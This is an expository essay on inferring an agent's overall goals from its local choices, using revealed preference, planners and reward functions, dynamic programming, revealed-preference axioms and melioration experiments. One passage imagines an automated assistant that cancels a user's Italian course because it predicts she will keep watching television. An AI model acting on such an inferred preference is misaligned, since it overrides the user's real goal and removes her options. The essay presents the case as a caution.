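# Inferring an Agent's Overall Goals from Its Local Choices

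## The inference from single choices to an overall goal

People often work out what someone wants by watching what that person chooses. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. For example, a shopper who takes pears when apples cost the same reveals a preference for pears. This method handles one decision at a time, but many things people want, such as a career, a certain level of savings or a way of spending their evenings, depend on more than one decision. To infer these larger goals, an observer has to take a further step, called the chaining inference. The observer sees that an agent (anything that chooses, whether a person, an animal or a program) preferred each option it took, and concludes that the agent prefers the whole course of events that those options add up to.

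A woman pays in January for an Italian course. On most evenings after dinner, she thinks about the exercises but watches another forty-minute episode of a series instead. By the end of December she has done this on 250 evenings, for a total of about 167 hours, and has given up the course. Each evening she knew of both options and freely chose the episode. Each of those decisions is a local choice, and the year of television that ends with the abandoned course is the chain. An observer who concludes that she wanted the chain credits her with an overall goal, meaning a preference for a whole sequence of events or for its end result.

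In numbered steps the reasoning runs like this:

1. On each evening she chose the episode over the exercises.
2. What an agent chooses, it prefers. So on each evening she preferred the episode.
3. The 250 choices and their results add up to a year of television and no Italian.
4. Whoever prefers every step of a course of events prefers the whole course.
5. Therefore she prefers the year of television and no Italian to a year in which she learns the language.

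Step 3 is arithmetic. The usual objection to step 2 is that people make mistakes, such as misreading labels or pressing the wrong button, but mistakes seem a poor explanation for choices made over 250 evenings. The argument depends mostly on step 4, which infers a property of the whole from a property of its parts. Such inferences work for some properties but not others. A wall of red bricks is red, but a wall of light bricks may still be too heavy to lift. Whether the inference works for preferences depends on how the agent chose. If the woman had considered the whole year each evening, each choice would already have been a choice about the year, and step 4 would add nothing doubtful. If she considered only the next forty minutes, she never made a choice about the year.

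### Prediction, explanation and endorsement

"She wants a year of television" can be a prediction that she will watch a year of television, an explanation that she acts as she does because she is aiming for that year, or a claim about endorsement, that she would want the year if she saw it as a whole.

Regular behavior is enough for prediction. By March, an observer with a record of sixty evenings could safely predict the sixty-first, and December by multiplication, without any view about what she wants. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* gives the extreme case of a superintelligent AI with all the world's video feeds and social science. It could predict and even manipulate people perfectly, and still conclude that humans are fully rational, so that whatever they do is what they want. Because its predictions would all come true, it would never have a failed one to correct that conclusion.

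When we explain behaviour by an agent's aims, we make a claim about what produces it, and so about what the agent would do if circumstances changed. Suppose two women have identical records up to the evening the television breaks. The one whose aim was to avoid Italian would find another way to avoid it, while the one drawn only by the episodes might well go back to the exercises, or to bed.

Goals may also explain behaviour well on one scale and badly on another. *Choice At Different Abstraction Levels*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that conscious goals explain people's intermediate-scale choices well, because people carry out their habits by conscious calculation. It says that people copy the habits themselves from associates, even when the habits do not fit together, and make up reasons afterwards. If that is right, a goal explains why the woman looked for the remote control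 and skipped the credits, but an observer should not expect a similar goal to explain her year. The essay offers this as a general picture of human choice rather than a measurement, but it does give a reason why explaining someone's evening by a goal should not make an observer confident of explaining their decade the same way.

Endorsement is even harder to infer from a record, because it concerns a choice the agent may never have faced. Someone would have to describe the whole year to her in January, including the 167 hours and the lapsed course, and ask whether she would accept it. She might say yes. An agent can also aim at something without endorsing it. A gambler who withdraws cash and drives an hour to a casino is aiming at a night of play, but he may wish he were not. People can also endorse an outcome they never aimed at. Two colleagues who chat for five minutes each morning may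 find after some years that they have a close friendship, which they never planned but would not give up.

An observer's evidence bears most directly on what the agent will do, while step 5 reads as a claim about why the agent does it or what the agent endorses. This mismatch accounts for much of the inference's appeal. As the observer's predictions keep coming true, each success feels like confirmation of the goal, though it confirms only the agent's habit of choosing that way.

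### A comment on chess programs

The worry about chains, in roughly these terms, comes from a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong. In October 2017 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, posted *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, in which he argued that even a complete record of behaviour doesn't determine an agent's values unless the observer assumes something about how rational the agent is. A commenter found this hard to reconcile with ordinary cases and proposed a tournament of a hundred chess programs. All would play by the same rules, but some would have private preferences. A "bishop keeper", for instance, would most like to win with both bishops still on the board, and would rather lose with both than lose without them. Inferring these preferences from moves seemed possible, and also useful, because a program that guessed its opponent's preference early could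 ignore many lines of play and look further ahead along the rest.

Armstrong answered that the chess programs illustrated his own point. A program whose goal is to keep its bishops may make the same moves as one built to win whose programmer set the value of a bishop too high.

The commenter then conceded that if the observer may not assume the agent is competent, even a move made one step from victory proves little, because the agent may have failed to see one step ahead. A wise observer who has learned an agent's tendencies in many particular situations, and can work out how "all the apparently preferred microchoices" might link up into a large pattern of behaviour, might conclude that the agent prefers the entire chain. The commenter doubted that this conclusion is justified, because full rationality is no longer assumed. People may not know how predictable they are, and they "might not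 actually prefer all that can be predicted from their pattern of behavior". The commenter also suggested tests, such as showing the agent parts of the chain in advance.

This argument comes from a forum comment and has no proof or data behind it. The commenter argues only that local choices do not establish that agents want their chains, not that agents fail to want them. The commenter also goes beyond the older point that people make mistakes and identifies where the inference can fail. An observer can be right about every choice, and about where the choices lead, and still be wrong about the goal. The cause is bounded rationality, which means choosing with limited foresight, attention, knowledge or computation. The woman with the Italian course may have judged each evening correctly but never considered what the evenings added up to.

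### Policies, reward functions and planners

Armstrong's post provides terms for stating this more exactly. A policy is a full description of what an agent does in every situation, including situations that have not come up. The woman's policy covers both evenings when the television works and evenings when it does not. A reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each state of affairs, or to each action in a state. It does not describe how well the agent pursues high numbers. A planner is whatever process turns the reward function into a policy. It need not be clever, and may be flawless calculation, habit, or a rule of taking whatever looks best in the next forty minutes.

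A planner p maps a reward function R to a policy p(R). Armstrong calls the pair (p, R) compatible with an agent when p(R) is the agent's actual policy. At least two compatible pairs yield the woman's 250 evenings of television. One combines a far-sighted planner with a reward function that ranks television above Italian. Another combines a planner that considers only what happens before bedtime with a reward function that ranks speaking Italian above nearly everything but gives a low score to an evening of exercises.

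Inverse reinforcement learning computes a reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from rewards and searches for a good policy. The inverse method must assume how the agent plans, because an agent that planned differently would have needed different rewards to produce the same acts.

People disagree about how seriously to take the resulting reward function. A commenter on Armstrong's post distinguished two cases. Some agents predict the consequences of their actions and pick the action that scores highest, as a chess computer does with its formula for valuing positions. For other agents, a reward function is just a convenient description, much as an astronomer can describe any solar system as turning around the Earth by adding enough epicycles (small circles riding on larger ones). A reward function of the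 second kind may be good enough for prediction, but claiming that an agent is aiming at something requires one of the first kind.

One more term is needed, because "preferred" in step 2 hides an ambiguity. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the reward that the agent can expect afterwards. The usual notation is Q(s, a), for action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = immediate reward + reward expected afterwards

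An agent with perfect foresight takes the action with the highest value. The action with the highest immediate reward may be a different one.

### Preferring a state and being able to reach it

The blogger nostalgebraist makes the same distinction with a diagram in *a confusion about preference orderings*. The diagram has three states, A, B and C. The agent starts in A, and it prefers C to A and A to B. It can stay where it is, move from A to B, or move from B to C, but it cannot go straight from A to C.

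```
What the agent prefers:       C  >  A  >  B
Moves the agent can make:     A --> B --> C
```

An agent that can plan at all will move from A to B to reach C, even though it likes B less than A. An observer who takes each move as a sign of liking would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers B to A.

Suppose an evening in A brings a reward of 1, an evening in B brings 0 and an evening in C brings 3, and the agent has ten evenings. If it moves to B at once, it gets 0 on the first evening and 3 on each of the remaining nine, so the value of moving is 27. If it stays in A for the first evening and then moves, it gets 1, then 0, then 3 on each of the remaining eight. The value of staying is therefore 25, so moving at once is better. An agent that looks only one evening ahead compares 1 with 0 and stays. It makes the same choice every evening and collects a total of 10.

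To apply the diagram to the Italian course, let A be an evening with the series, B an evening with the verb tables, and C an evening with an Italian novel that the student can read. A student who opens the verb tables has not shown that she enjoys them more than television. The woman who spends 250 evenings with the series shows quite reliably that she likes A better than B. Her choices do not show whether she also likes C better than A but never looked that far ahead, or does not care about Italian novels.

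A far-sighted agent's single step reveals a lot about where it wants to end up but little about what it likes at the moment. A short-sighted agent's step shows what it likes at the moment, and the agent may end up somewhere it would not have chosen. Because the two kinds of agent can mislead an observer in opposite directions, the observer has to know which kind this is before beginning the chaining inference, and the choices alone may not be enough to tell.

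Nostalgebraist considers a way to keep the simple reading that agents always move towards what they prefer. One could wait to see which moves are possible and which the agent makes, then define its preferences to match. On that definition, the agent in the diagram "prefers" B to A because it went to B. But its preferences then change whenever the available routes do. Someone who devises a five-stage plan would count as having acquired a new taste for each stage, and there would be no difference between wanting a thing for itself and wanting it as a means. Standard treatments of sequential decisions avoid this by specifying the rewards first, independently of which states the agent can reach, and accounting for reachability only in the planning.

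The same post discusses what philosophers call a money pump, a case in which step 4 fails outright. A trader prefers a watch to a ring, a pen to the watch, and the ring to the pen, and will pay a dollar for each exchange. Starting with the ring and ten dollars, the trader makes three exchanges, each preferred at the time, and ends with the ring and seven dollars, which the trader considers worse than not trading at all. The usual conclusion is that circular preferences are irrational. Nostalgebraist argues instead that the pump works only on an agent that takes every attractive step without looking further, and that such an agent would also fail to get from A to C in the harmless diagram above. The loss comes from the lack of planning at least as much as from the circular preferences. A trader who could plan would foresee ending with seven dollars and refuse to make all three exchanges, though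 it is not obvious at which point such a trader ought to stop.

A commenter on the post objects that, strictly speaking, people have preferences over entire histories of the world, past and future included, and that talk of preferring one momentary state to another is a useful shorthand. An agent who keeps paying to trade in a circle may simply like that strange history, and orthodox decision theory does not classify such a preference as irrational. This seems correct as a point about decision theory, but it does not help an observer much, because it allows any chain of choices to be what the agent wanted. The observer would see the same payments from a trader who likes going in circles as from one who has not noticed the circle.

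### Acting on an inferred goal

Some purposes require only a forecast of what people will do. A streaming company deciding how many servers to run at nine in the evening can get a good one from the woman's record. Her goal matters, however, once a system acts on her behalf. Suppose an automated assistant detects that she never opens the exercises, cancels the course to save her the fee, and keeps the next series ready. Its forecast that she will watch television becomes more accurate because it has removed the alternative. But if she skipped the exercises only because she wasn't thinking past bedtime, the assistant has reinforced a habit that conflicts with her goal.

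Designers of AI systems face a general version of this problem. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, observe that technical proposals for AI safety often presuppose that AI systems should follow human preferences, and that writers often leave the meaning of "human preferences" at an intuitive level. An instruction to give people what they prefer leads to different acts depending on whether it refers to the next episode or to the year. Dale and Saad also doubt that preferences are the right target, given that some people are sadists. This objection would stand even if every inference about what people want were sound.

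Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used training method, turns small choices into a numerical target. People compare a model's outputs, developers fit a reward model (a program that scores outputs) to those comparisons, and training then pushes the model towards high scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges that the optimisation relies only on reward models and that the method assumes ideas of preference, reward and cost from different fields converge. When a person's preference at one step differs from their preference for the whole, a single score can represent only one of them.

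Armstrong later proposed a more laborious method, which *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes. It starts with "partial preferences", which are simple judgments that one thing is better than another, each recorded with the mental model the person was using at the time. It then sorts these by level, with preferences about one's own preferences above ordinary ones, and combines them from the top down into a single ranking of whole histories of the world. For the woman with the Italian course, the method would consider a wish to be someone who watches less television before it considered her choice on any of the 250 evenings.

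## When the inference is valid

The chaining inference works for an agent with perfect foresight, because each of its choices is about the whole course of events. Mathematicians and economists have proved several results of this kind, and the conditions they had to assume show where a real person may differ from the ideal agent.

### Plans that no single change improves

An agent's complete plan specifies what it would do in every situation, including those that never come up. If the agent could never do better from any point on by changing only its choice at that point, then no combination of changes would help either, and the whole plan is optimal. Game theorists call this the one-shot deviation principle. Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* proves it for one person choosing a path through a tree of options, and credits it to David Blackwell, who formulated it in 1965 for dynamic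 programming (the mathematics of decisions made in stages).

The proof works backwards. Suppose a better plan exists and differs from the agent's plan at five points. From the last of these points onwards, the two plans differ by a single choice. Since no single change helps, the agent can return to its original choice there and lose nothing. This leaves a plan with four changes that is at least as good. Repeating the step eventually leaves a single change that still improves on the agent's plan. The test ruled out any such change, so no better plan exists.

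Ray's proof requires two conditions. First, when two courses of events share a beginning, whichever is better overall must also be better from the point where they diverge. Second, the far future must matter less and less, so that a plan with endless changes gains almost nothing over one with finitely many. Both conditions hold for any problem that ends after a fixed number of steps with a payoff at the end, and for an endless problem in which the agent discounts later rewards and adds them all up.

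*Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2015) describes an endless game in which the principle fails. Two players with identical payoffs take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Each gets 1/n if the game stops at an even-numbered turn n, −1/n if it stops at an odd-numbered turn n, and 1 if it never stops. Suppose the player who moves on odd turns always continues and the player who moves on even turns always stops. The game then stops at turn 2, and each gets 1/2. If the second player lets one of their turns pass before stopping, the game stops at turn 4 and each gets 1/4. Letting any larger finite number of turns pass gives them even less, yet never stopping would give them 1. The backward proof cannot start because there is no last turn.

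The same paper states explicitly that each player must correctly foresee all later decisions, including their own. This matters in short, ordinary problems too. In the earlier diagram, the student can get from the series (A, worth 1 an evening) to the Italian novel (C, worth 3) only through the verb tables (B, worth 0). Suppose she plans always to stay where she is, which brings her 10 over ten evenings. If she changed only the first evening's choice, she would move to B and stay there, for a total of 0. No single change on the evenings an observer sees would help her, although moving to B and then straight to C would bring her 27. The plan fails the test only at B, where moving to C would bring 3 an evening. The observer never sees this failure because the student never reaches B.

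To apply the principle to her, the observer has to know what she would do at the verb tables, or assume that she would act well there. If she expects to get stuck at B, staying in A is sensible and does not show that she prefers ten evenings of television to nine of novels.

Richard Bellman, who founded dynamic programming, stated the converse, that the parts of an optimal plan are themselves optimal. According to Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, whatever the first decision is, the remaining decisions of an optimal plan must be optimal for the state that the first decision leads to. For a process judged only by its final state, write f_N(s) for the best final result that the agent can reach from state s with N decisions left. Then

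f_N(s) = the largest f_{N−1}(s′) among the states s′ that one decision can reach from s

An agent that follows this rule judges each possible next state by the best ending it can still reach from there, so it is already comparing whole courses of events when it makes a local choice.

The rule also reduces the computation that perfect foresight requires. With two options on each of 250 evenings, there are 2^250 possible sequences to compare, or about 2 × 10^75. If all that matters is how many evenings of exercises the student has done so far, Bellman's method needs one value for each possible count on each evening, or about 31,000 values. Each evening, an ideal agent only needs correct values for the states it could be in tomorrow.

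Even for this agent, we can infer only that it likes the chain at least as well as every other chain it could have had. It may still dislike much of what the chain contains, such as the verb tables.

### Adding up local advantages

A formula called the performance difference lemma gives the exact relation between local choices and the whole. It comes from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, and in the notation of Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, with J for the value from the starting state, it reads:

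J(π′) − J(π) = E_π′ [ Σ_t γ^t A^π(s_t, a_t) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- π and π′ are two policies, and J(π) is the total reward that an agent can expect if it follows π from the start.
- s_t and a_t are the state and the action at step t, and Σ_t adds up over all steps.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t times its size.
- E_π′ is the average over the courses of events that π′ may produce.
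- A^π(s, a) is the advantage of action a in state s. It equals Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), where Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking a now and following π afterwards, and V^π(s) is the value of following π from now on.

We can see why the formula holds by delaying an agent's switch from π′ to π one step at a time. If the agent follows π′ for one step and then switches to π, it gains the advantage of its first action compared with following π throughout. If it waits one more step before switching, it also gains the advantage of its second action, discounted once. Each further delay adds another discounted advantage, until the agent follows π′ throughout.

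The one-shot deviation principle follows from the sum. If no action in any state has a positive advantage over π, every term is zero or negative, so no other policy can beat π.

Suppose the student from the earlier example has three evenings, with no discounting (γ = 1). Her best plan, π, is to move to the verb tables, then to the novel, and stay there, for a total of 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. Her actual policy, π′, is to watch the series every evening, for a total of 3. The advantages should therefore add up to 3 − 6 = −3.

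| Evening | Best total still possible | Value of watching tonight, then following the best plan | True advantage of watching | Advantage counting tonight only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 + 3 = 4 | −2 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | −3 | +2 |

If she watches television on the first evening, she gets 1 and can still get 3 over the remaining two evenings by doing the verb tables and then reading. On the third evening it is too late to benefit from the verb tables, so watching is the best plan and its advantage is 0. The last column shows how a student who thinks only about tonight would compare the same options. She would conclude that three evenings of television are worth 2 more than the best plan, when they are actually worth 3 less.

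The lemma therefore supports the chaining inference only if the advantages are the true ones. Her choices are evidence of what she believed the advantages were. If an observer puts her estimates into the formula, the total may have the wrong sign, even though each estimate was accurate about the evening it covered.

A better course of events may also include steps that look bad by themselves. Measured against the policy of staying wherever she is, moving to the verb tables has an advantage of −3, moving on to the novel has +6, and staying with the novel has 0. The whole course is still 3 better than staying where she started.

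Kakade and Langford point out that the formula averages advantages over the states that the *new* policy visits. An agent may find nothing to improve in the states it usually enters and still be far from optimal, because the large advantages lie in states it rarely visits. Their example is a line of states in which two of the three actions lead back and one leads forward. With 50 states, an agent that acts at random needs about 10^15 steps to reach the goal, so an agent that learns the value of actions only by trying them may never learn the value of reaching the far end.

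### Choices without cycles

Economists usually start from the choices and look for a preference that fits them. Three axioms state what it takes for a shopper's revealed preferences between baskets of goods to be consistent, where any other basket she could have afforded counts as one she passed over:

- The weak axiom forbids direct reversals. If she reveals a preference for one basket over a different one, she must never reveal the opposite.
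- The strong axiom forbids cycles of any length among different baskets.
- The generalized axiom leaves room for indifference. It forbids a cycle only if, at some point in it, the basket she passed over was strictly cheaper than the one she bought.

A shopper with two coins a week, who buys one piece of fruit each time, can satisfy the weak axiom and break both of the others:

| Week | Price of a pear | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | She buys |
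|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | a pear |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | an apple |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | an orange |

One week a shopper buys a pear when an apple is cheaper. The next week she buys an apple when an orange is cheaper, and the week after that, an orange when a pear is cheaper. Any two of these choices fit some ranking of the three fruits, but no ranking fits all three choices.

Checking choices in pairs is enough in some settings. With only two goods, the weak axiom implies the strong one. *Transitivity of preferences*, by Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, traces this result to 1958 and extends it to more goods under a condition on prices and incomes. In general, however, checking pairs is not enough. *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference*, by Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019), shows that an economist can still represent choices that satisfy only the weak axiom, but has to give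 each pairwise choice its own "local" utility function (a function that assigns a number to each option), and these local preferences do not combine into one overall preference.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the generalized axiom is enough for a single function. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out his theorem with a short proof. Take any finite record of purchases and prices. It satisfies the generalized axiom exactly when there is one utility function, continuous, concave and strictly increasing in every good, that each purchase maximises within its budget. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.)

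The proof also shows how to build the function. Let x_t be the basket bought in week t and p_t the prices that week, and write p_t·x for the cost of basket x at those prices. One looks for a number u_t and a positive number λ_t for each week such that, for every pair of weeks s and t,

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t)

The utility of any basket x is then the smallest of the values u_t + λ_t (p_t·x − p_t·x_t).

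For instance, a shopper buys one pear and four apples in a week when pears cost 2 and apples cost 1, and four pears and one apple in a second week, when the prices are swapped. She spends 6 each week, and the other week's basket would have cost her 9. The inequalities hold with both u's at 0 and both λ's at 1. The utility of a basket is then the smaller of 2 × pears + apples − 6 and pears + 2 × apples − 6. No basket she could afford in either week has a utility above 0, and both baskets she bought have a utility of exactly 0. But the inequalities also hold if u is 1 for the second week, which would mean she prefers the second basket. So some utility function is guaranteed to fit her choices, but we can't tell from them which of the two baskets she prefers.

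The theorem has content only if we assume that the shopper prefers more to less and that her preferences stay the same. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without the first assumption, a constant utility function, which makes her indifferent between everything, would fit any record. Ferreira and Gravel (2017) observe in *Choice with Time* that without the second, any behaviour could be explained by preferences that change at every period. They work out tests for more limited kinds of change. In one of their models, a person takes either the best option or whatever she took last time. If the woman with the Italian course chose this way, her 250 evenings of television might contain only a handful of real comparisons, and the length of the record would add little evidence.

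Afriat's utility function ranks single baskets, not the total of a year's shopping. Transitivity links comparisons, so someone who prefers pears to apples and apples to oranges also prefers pears to oranges. It can establish a preference between whole years only if the options compared are whole years. Suppose that in January someone had offered the woman a year with one evening of television against a year with none, then two evenings against one, and so on up to 250 against 249. If she had taken the extra evening every time, and her comparisons were stable and transitive, the observer could rightly conclude that she prefers the year with 250 evenings to the year with none. Her actual choices were each between one more episode and a set of exercises, so transitivity can't link them into a preference between years.

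### Consistency over a sequence

A simple coherence theorem (a result about which patterns of behaviour could be optimal for some goal) extends consistency to sequences of choices. In its setting, an agent acts for a fixed number of steps, and each action leads to exactly one next state. The agent is rewarded only for its final state.

Suppose that at some step the agent could move to either of two states, X and Y, and that it picks X when coming from one place and Y when coming from another. If its policy is optimal, X and Y must be equally good, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. If such equalities link all the possible final states together, the policy can be optimal only for an agent that is indifferent among them. Otherwise, the policy is optimal for at least one ranking that places some final states above others.

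For example, an agent might be able to move each evening to any of A, B and C, but always stay where it is. When it starts in A, it stays there though it could have moved to C, and when it starts in C, it stays there though it could have moved to A. The same holds for every other pair. Its behaviour is easy to predict, but no preference about where it ends up can explain it.

The theorem is simplified in several respects. It extends easily to actions with random outcomes, and approximate versions hold for nearly optimal agents. But the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in, and the theorem assumes the agent has no memory apart from the state itself.

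The most important assumption is that only the final outcome has value to the agent. Without it, every policy is optimal for some set of rewards, because each action the agent takes could carry a reward large enough to outweigh everything later. A television episode is pleasant while it lasts, so a consistent record of evenings spent watching television fits a preference for the evenings themselves as well as it fits a preference for the year they lead to.

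### How small errors add up

Nobody values actions exactly right, so it matters how far the inference can go wrong when an agent is only slightly mistaken. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, give the answer for an agent that always takes the action it rates highest. If it misjudges the value of each action by at most ε, its total loss compared with the best policy is at most

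2ε / (1 − γ)

This bound follows quickly from the performance difference lemma. The agent rates its chosen action at least as high as the best one, and each rating is off by at most ε, so the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Its true advantage over the best policy is therefore at least −2ε. The discount weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the loss can be as large as 0.2 × 100 = 20.

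Singh and Yee prove this as an upper limit, and a simple case reaches it. An agent chooses endlessly between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.8. Always taking the better action is worth 100 in total, and always taking the worse one is worth 80. But at any single step the two actions are worth 100 and 99.8, because the agent can return to the better one at the next step. If it underrates the better action by 0.1 and overrates the worse one by 0.1, the two look equal, and it may take the worse one every time. It would then lose a fifth of the possible total through errors of about 0.1 per cent in each estimate.

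Singh and Yee present the bound as reassurance to engineers, since it means that small errors cannot have unlimited consequences. It is less reassuring for someone inferring goals, because the possible loss grows as γ approaches 1, meaning that the agent cares a great deal about the distant future. With γ = 0.5, the same errors could cause a loss of at most 0.4. Local choices are the least reliable guide to the overall goals of agents with γ near 1, which are the agents whose goals an observer would most like to know.

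The bound describes the worst case, in which the errors favour the worse action at every step. Errors that vary at random from step to step will usually cause a smaller loss. A fixed error, such as always ignoring how tonight's exercises affect later evenings, biases every choice in the same direction.

A small loss can also be harmful. Singh and Yee caution that when the whole point of a task is to reach some goal, heavy discounting can make never reaching it look nearly as good as reaching it. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is 50 steps away is worth only about 0.005 now. Errors too small for an observer to notice may therefore keep an agent from ever setting out toward the only thing it wants.

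### What the inference assumes

Given a last step or enough discounting, an observer may pass from an agent's local choices to a preference for the whole chain under four assumptions:

- The agent has full foresight. It counts what each action leads to later as well as what it brings at once, so that its preference at each step follows the action's full value.
- Its beliefs are correct, including its beliefs about what it will do itself in situations it has not yet reached. Otherwise it may turn down a good course of events because it wrongly expects to abandon it halfway.
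- It evaluates its choices jointly, as parts of one course of events.
- Its comparisons are stable and transitive, so that the observer can join a preference from January to one from June and arrive at a single ranking.

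## Choices that ignore their effect on later choices

An agent can compare its options accurately at every step and still do badly if each choice changes how rewarding the same options will be later. Psychologists call it melioration when an agent habitually takes whichever option is currently more rewarding and ignores that effect. A meliorator lacks full foresight, the first condition for the chaining inference, even when the consequences it ignores are only seconds away.

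*Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of someone who eats only hamburgers and caviar. She enjoys hamburgers the same amount however many she has had lately, but caviar becomes less special the more often she eats it. If she planned ahead, she would ration the caviar so that it was always clearly better than a hamburger when she had it. If she is a meliorator, she eats caviar whenever it is better than a hamburger at the time, and stops only when it is no better. She never chooses the food that is worse at the time, but she loses most of the pleasure that caviar could have given her.

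For a choice over two periods, the amounts she settles on satisfy

(∂U₁/∂C₁ + μ · ∂U₂/∂C₁) / P_C = (∂U₁/∂H₁) / P_H

where:

- C₁ and H₁ are the amounts of caviar and hamburger she eats in the first period, and P_C and P_H are their prices.
- ∂U₁/∂C₁ and ∂U₁/∂H₁ are the extra enjoyment she gets now from a little more of each.
- ∂U₂/∂C₁ is the effect of today's caviar on her enjoyment in the second period, which is negative here.
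- μ is the weight she gives to that later effect.

When μ = 1, she counts the later effect in full and maximizes her total enjoyment. When μ = 0, the term disappears and she meliorates. In the terms used earlier, an agent with full foresight ranks actions by their value Q, while a meliorator ranks them by immediate reward alone.

When today's choice has no effect on later payoffs, the term that μ multiplies is zero, so a meliorator and a maximizer choose alike. An observer who has watched someone only in such situations can't tell which of the two she is, no matter how many of her choices they have seen.

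### An experiment with two keys

Herrnstein and two of his co-authors had tested melioration on people in 1986. Each of 17 subjects sat in front of two keys and a light. When the light was on, pressing either key earned two cents. The light then went out for some seconds before the next choice. After 100 practice presses, the subjects had ten minutes to earn as much as they could. The experimenters advised them to complete as many trials as possible but did not explain what controlled the delays.

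The delay after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the delay after key 2, but both delays grew with the share of key 1 among the last ten choices. The best strategy was to press key 2 every time, apart from a negligible effect at the end. None of the 17 subjects did this. All but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and more than 40% pressed key 1 at least 90% of the time. Someone who pressed only key 1 would earn 67% of the maximum.

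Suppose the delays are 2 + 4p seconds after key 1 and 4 + 4p seconds after key 2, where p is the share of key 1 in the last ten choices. Herrnstein and colleagues used these delays in several later experiments.

| Share of key 1 in the last ten choices | Delay after key 1 | Delay after key 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 0.5 | 4 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 1 | 6 seconds | 8 seconds |

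A subject who presses only key 2 waits 4 seconds each time, which allows 150 presses in ten minutes and earns $3. One who presses only key 1 waits 6 seconds each time and earns $2. Each press of key 1 saves 2 seconds immediately, but it also counts among the last ten choices for the next ten presses and adds 0.4 seconds to each of those delays. The added delays total 4 seconds, so each press of key 1 results in a net loss of 2 seconds.

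A subject cannot easily discover this by trying both keys. If she has been pressing key 2 and switches to key 1, her first press takes 2 seconds and her next takes 2.4. Her total time stays below what it would have been on key 2 for ten presses and matches it on the eleventh. After that, each press takes 2 seconds longer than her old presses on key 2. If she then goes back to key 2, her first press takes 8 seconds, and she needs five slow presses before key 2 is as fast as key 1 was when she left it. Herrnstein and colleagues see the same pattern in overwork. As long hours spoil a person's time with family and friends, work becomes more attractive by comparison, so the person works even more.

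Unlike in the case of the Italian course, the observer here knows the overall goal, because the experimenters set it and paid for it. An observer using the chaining inference would still conclude that subjects who kept pressing key 1 preferred earning $2 to earning $3, even though they preferred only the shorter wait at each press.

### What makes people meliorate

In 1993 Herrnstein and colleagues reported five experiments with a "money machine" on a computer screen. Subjects pressed a left or right arrow (or, in the last experiment, clicked one of two boxes) to collect a payment. Either the size of the payment or the time it took depended on the subject's recent choices. The averaging window was the number of recent choices that counted. The researchers scored each subject on a melioration index, where 1 means perfect melioration and, in most of these designs, a score near 0 means near-perfect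 maximization.

| Experiment | Subjects | Conditions compared | Average melioration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Overusing one option lowers the value of both | 64 | Window of 6 or 20 choices | 0.17 or 0.31 |
| 2. Overusing either option lowers its own value | 16 | Window of 6 or 20 choices, first round | 0.47 or 0.73 |
| 3. One option always better by a fixed amount | 44 | Payoffs differ in coin value or in delay | 0.31 or 0.78 |
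| 4. Delays as in the two-key example, coins earned | 64 | Window of 3 or 10 choices | 0.46 or 0.85 |
| 5. The same delays, with different instructions | 36 | No hint, medium hint or strong hint | 0.86, 0.73 or 0.40 |

People meliorated more when the effect of their choices was spread over a longer window, which made it harder to notice. They also meliorated more when the payoff was a delay they had to judge for themselves than when it was a number on the screen. In the fourth experiment, subjects were far from maximizing even with a window of three choices, which covered only about 15 seconds.

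The fourth experiment also tested whether impatience caused the error. In one condition subjects lost every coin that dropped, so they did best by making coins fall as slowly as possible. Because of how the delays worked, this meant repeatedly choosing the coin that currently fell faster, so an impatient subject would have done well. With a window of ten, subjects still mostly did badly, because they kept choosing the coin that currently fell slower. They did slightly better than when they were earning coins, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Impatience may have played a small part, but most of the error seems to have come from ignoring the later effect of each choice.

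In the fifth experiment, the medium hint told subjects that repeated choices might change the speed of payment. The strong hint stated which option sped up both payments and which slowed both down. Of the 12 people who got the strong hint, three came close to maximizing, two still meliorated, and the rest fell in between. Only one of the 12 with the medium hint came close to maximizing, and none of the 12 without a hint did. Some subjects who had often chosen badly could state a reasonable rule afterwards. Others said they had not fully believed the instructions, or had come to doubt them because of what they saw on the screen.

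The researchers disagreed about whether the subjects in this last result had failed to understand the effect or failed to resist the faster payment. The difference matters to an observer because a subject who doesn't understand the effect will choose differently once she does, while one who understands it may keep choosing the same way and regret it. In either case, her choices are poor evidence that she wanted the lower total.

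Herrnstein and colleagues do not think people always meliorate. They point out that people avoid drugs for fear of addiction, and eat little during the day to enjoy dinner more. In their first experiment, subjects' choices were much closer to maximization. The weight μ thus depends on the situation as well as the person, so an observer can't assume that a value measured in one setting holds in another.

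### Preferences that change as the date approaches

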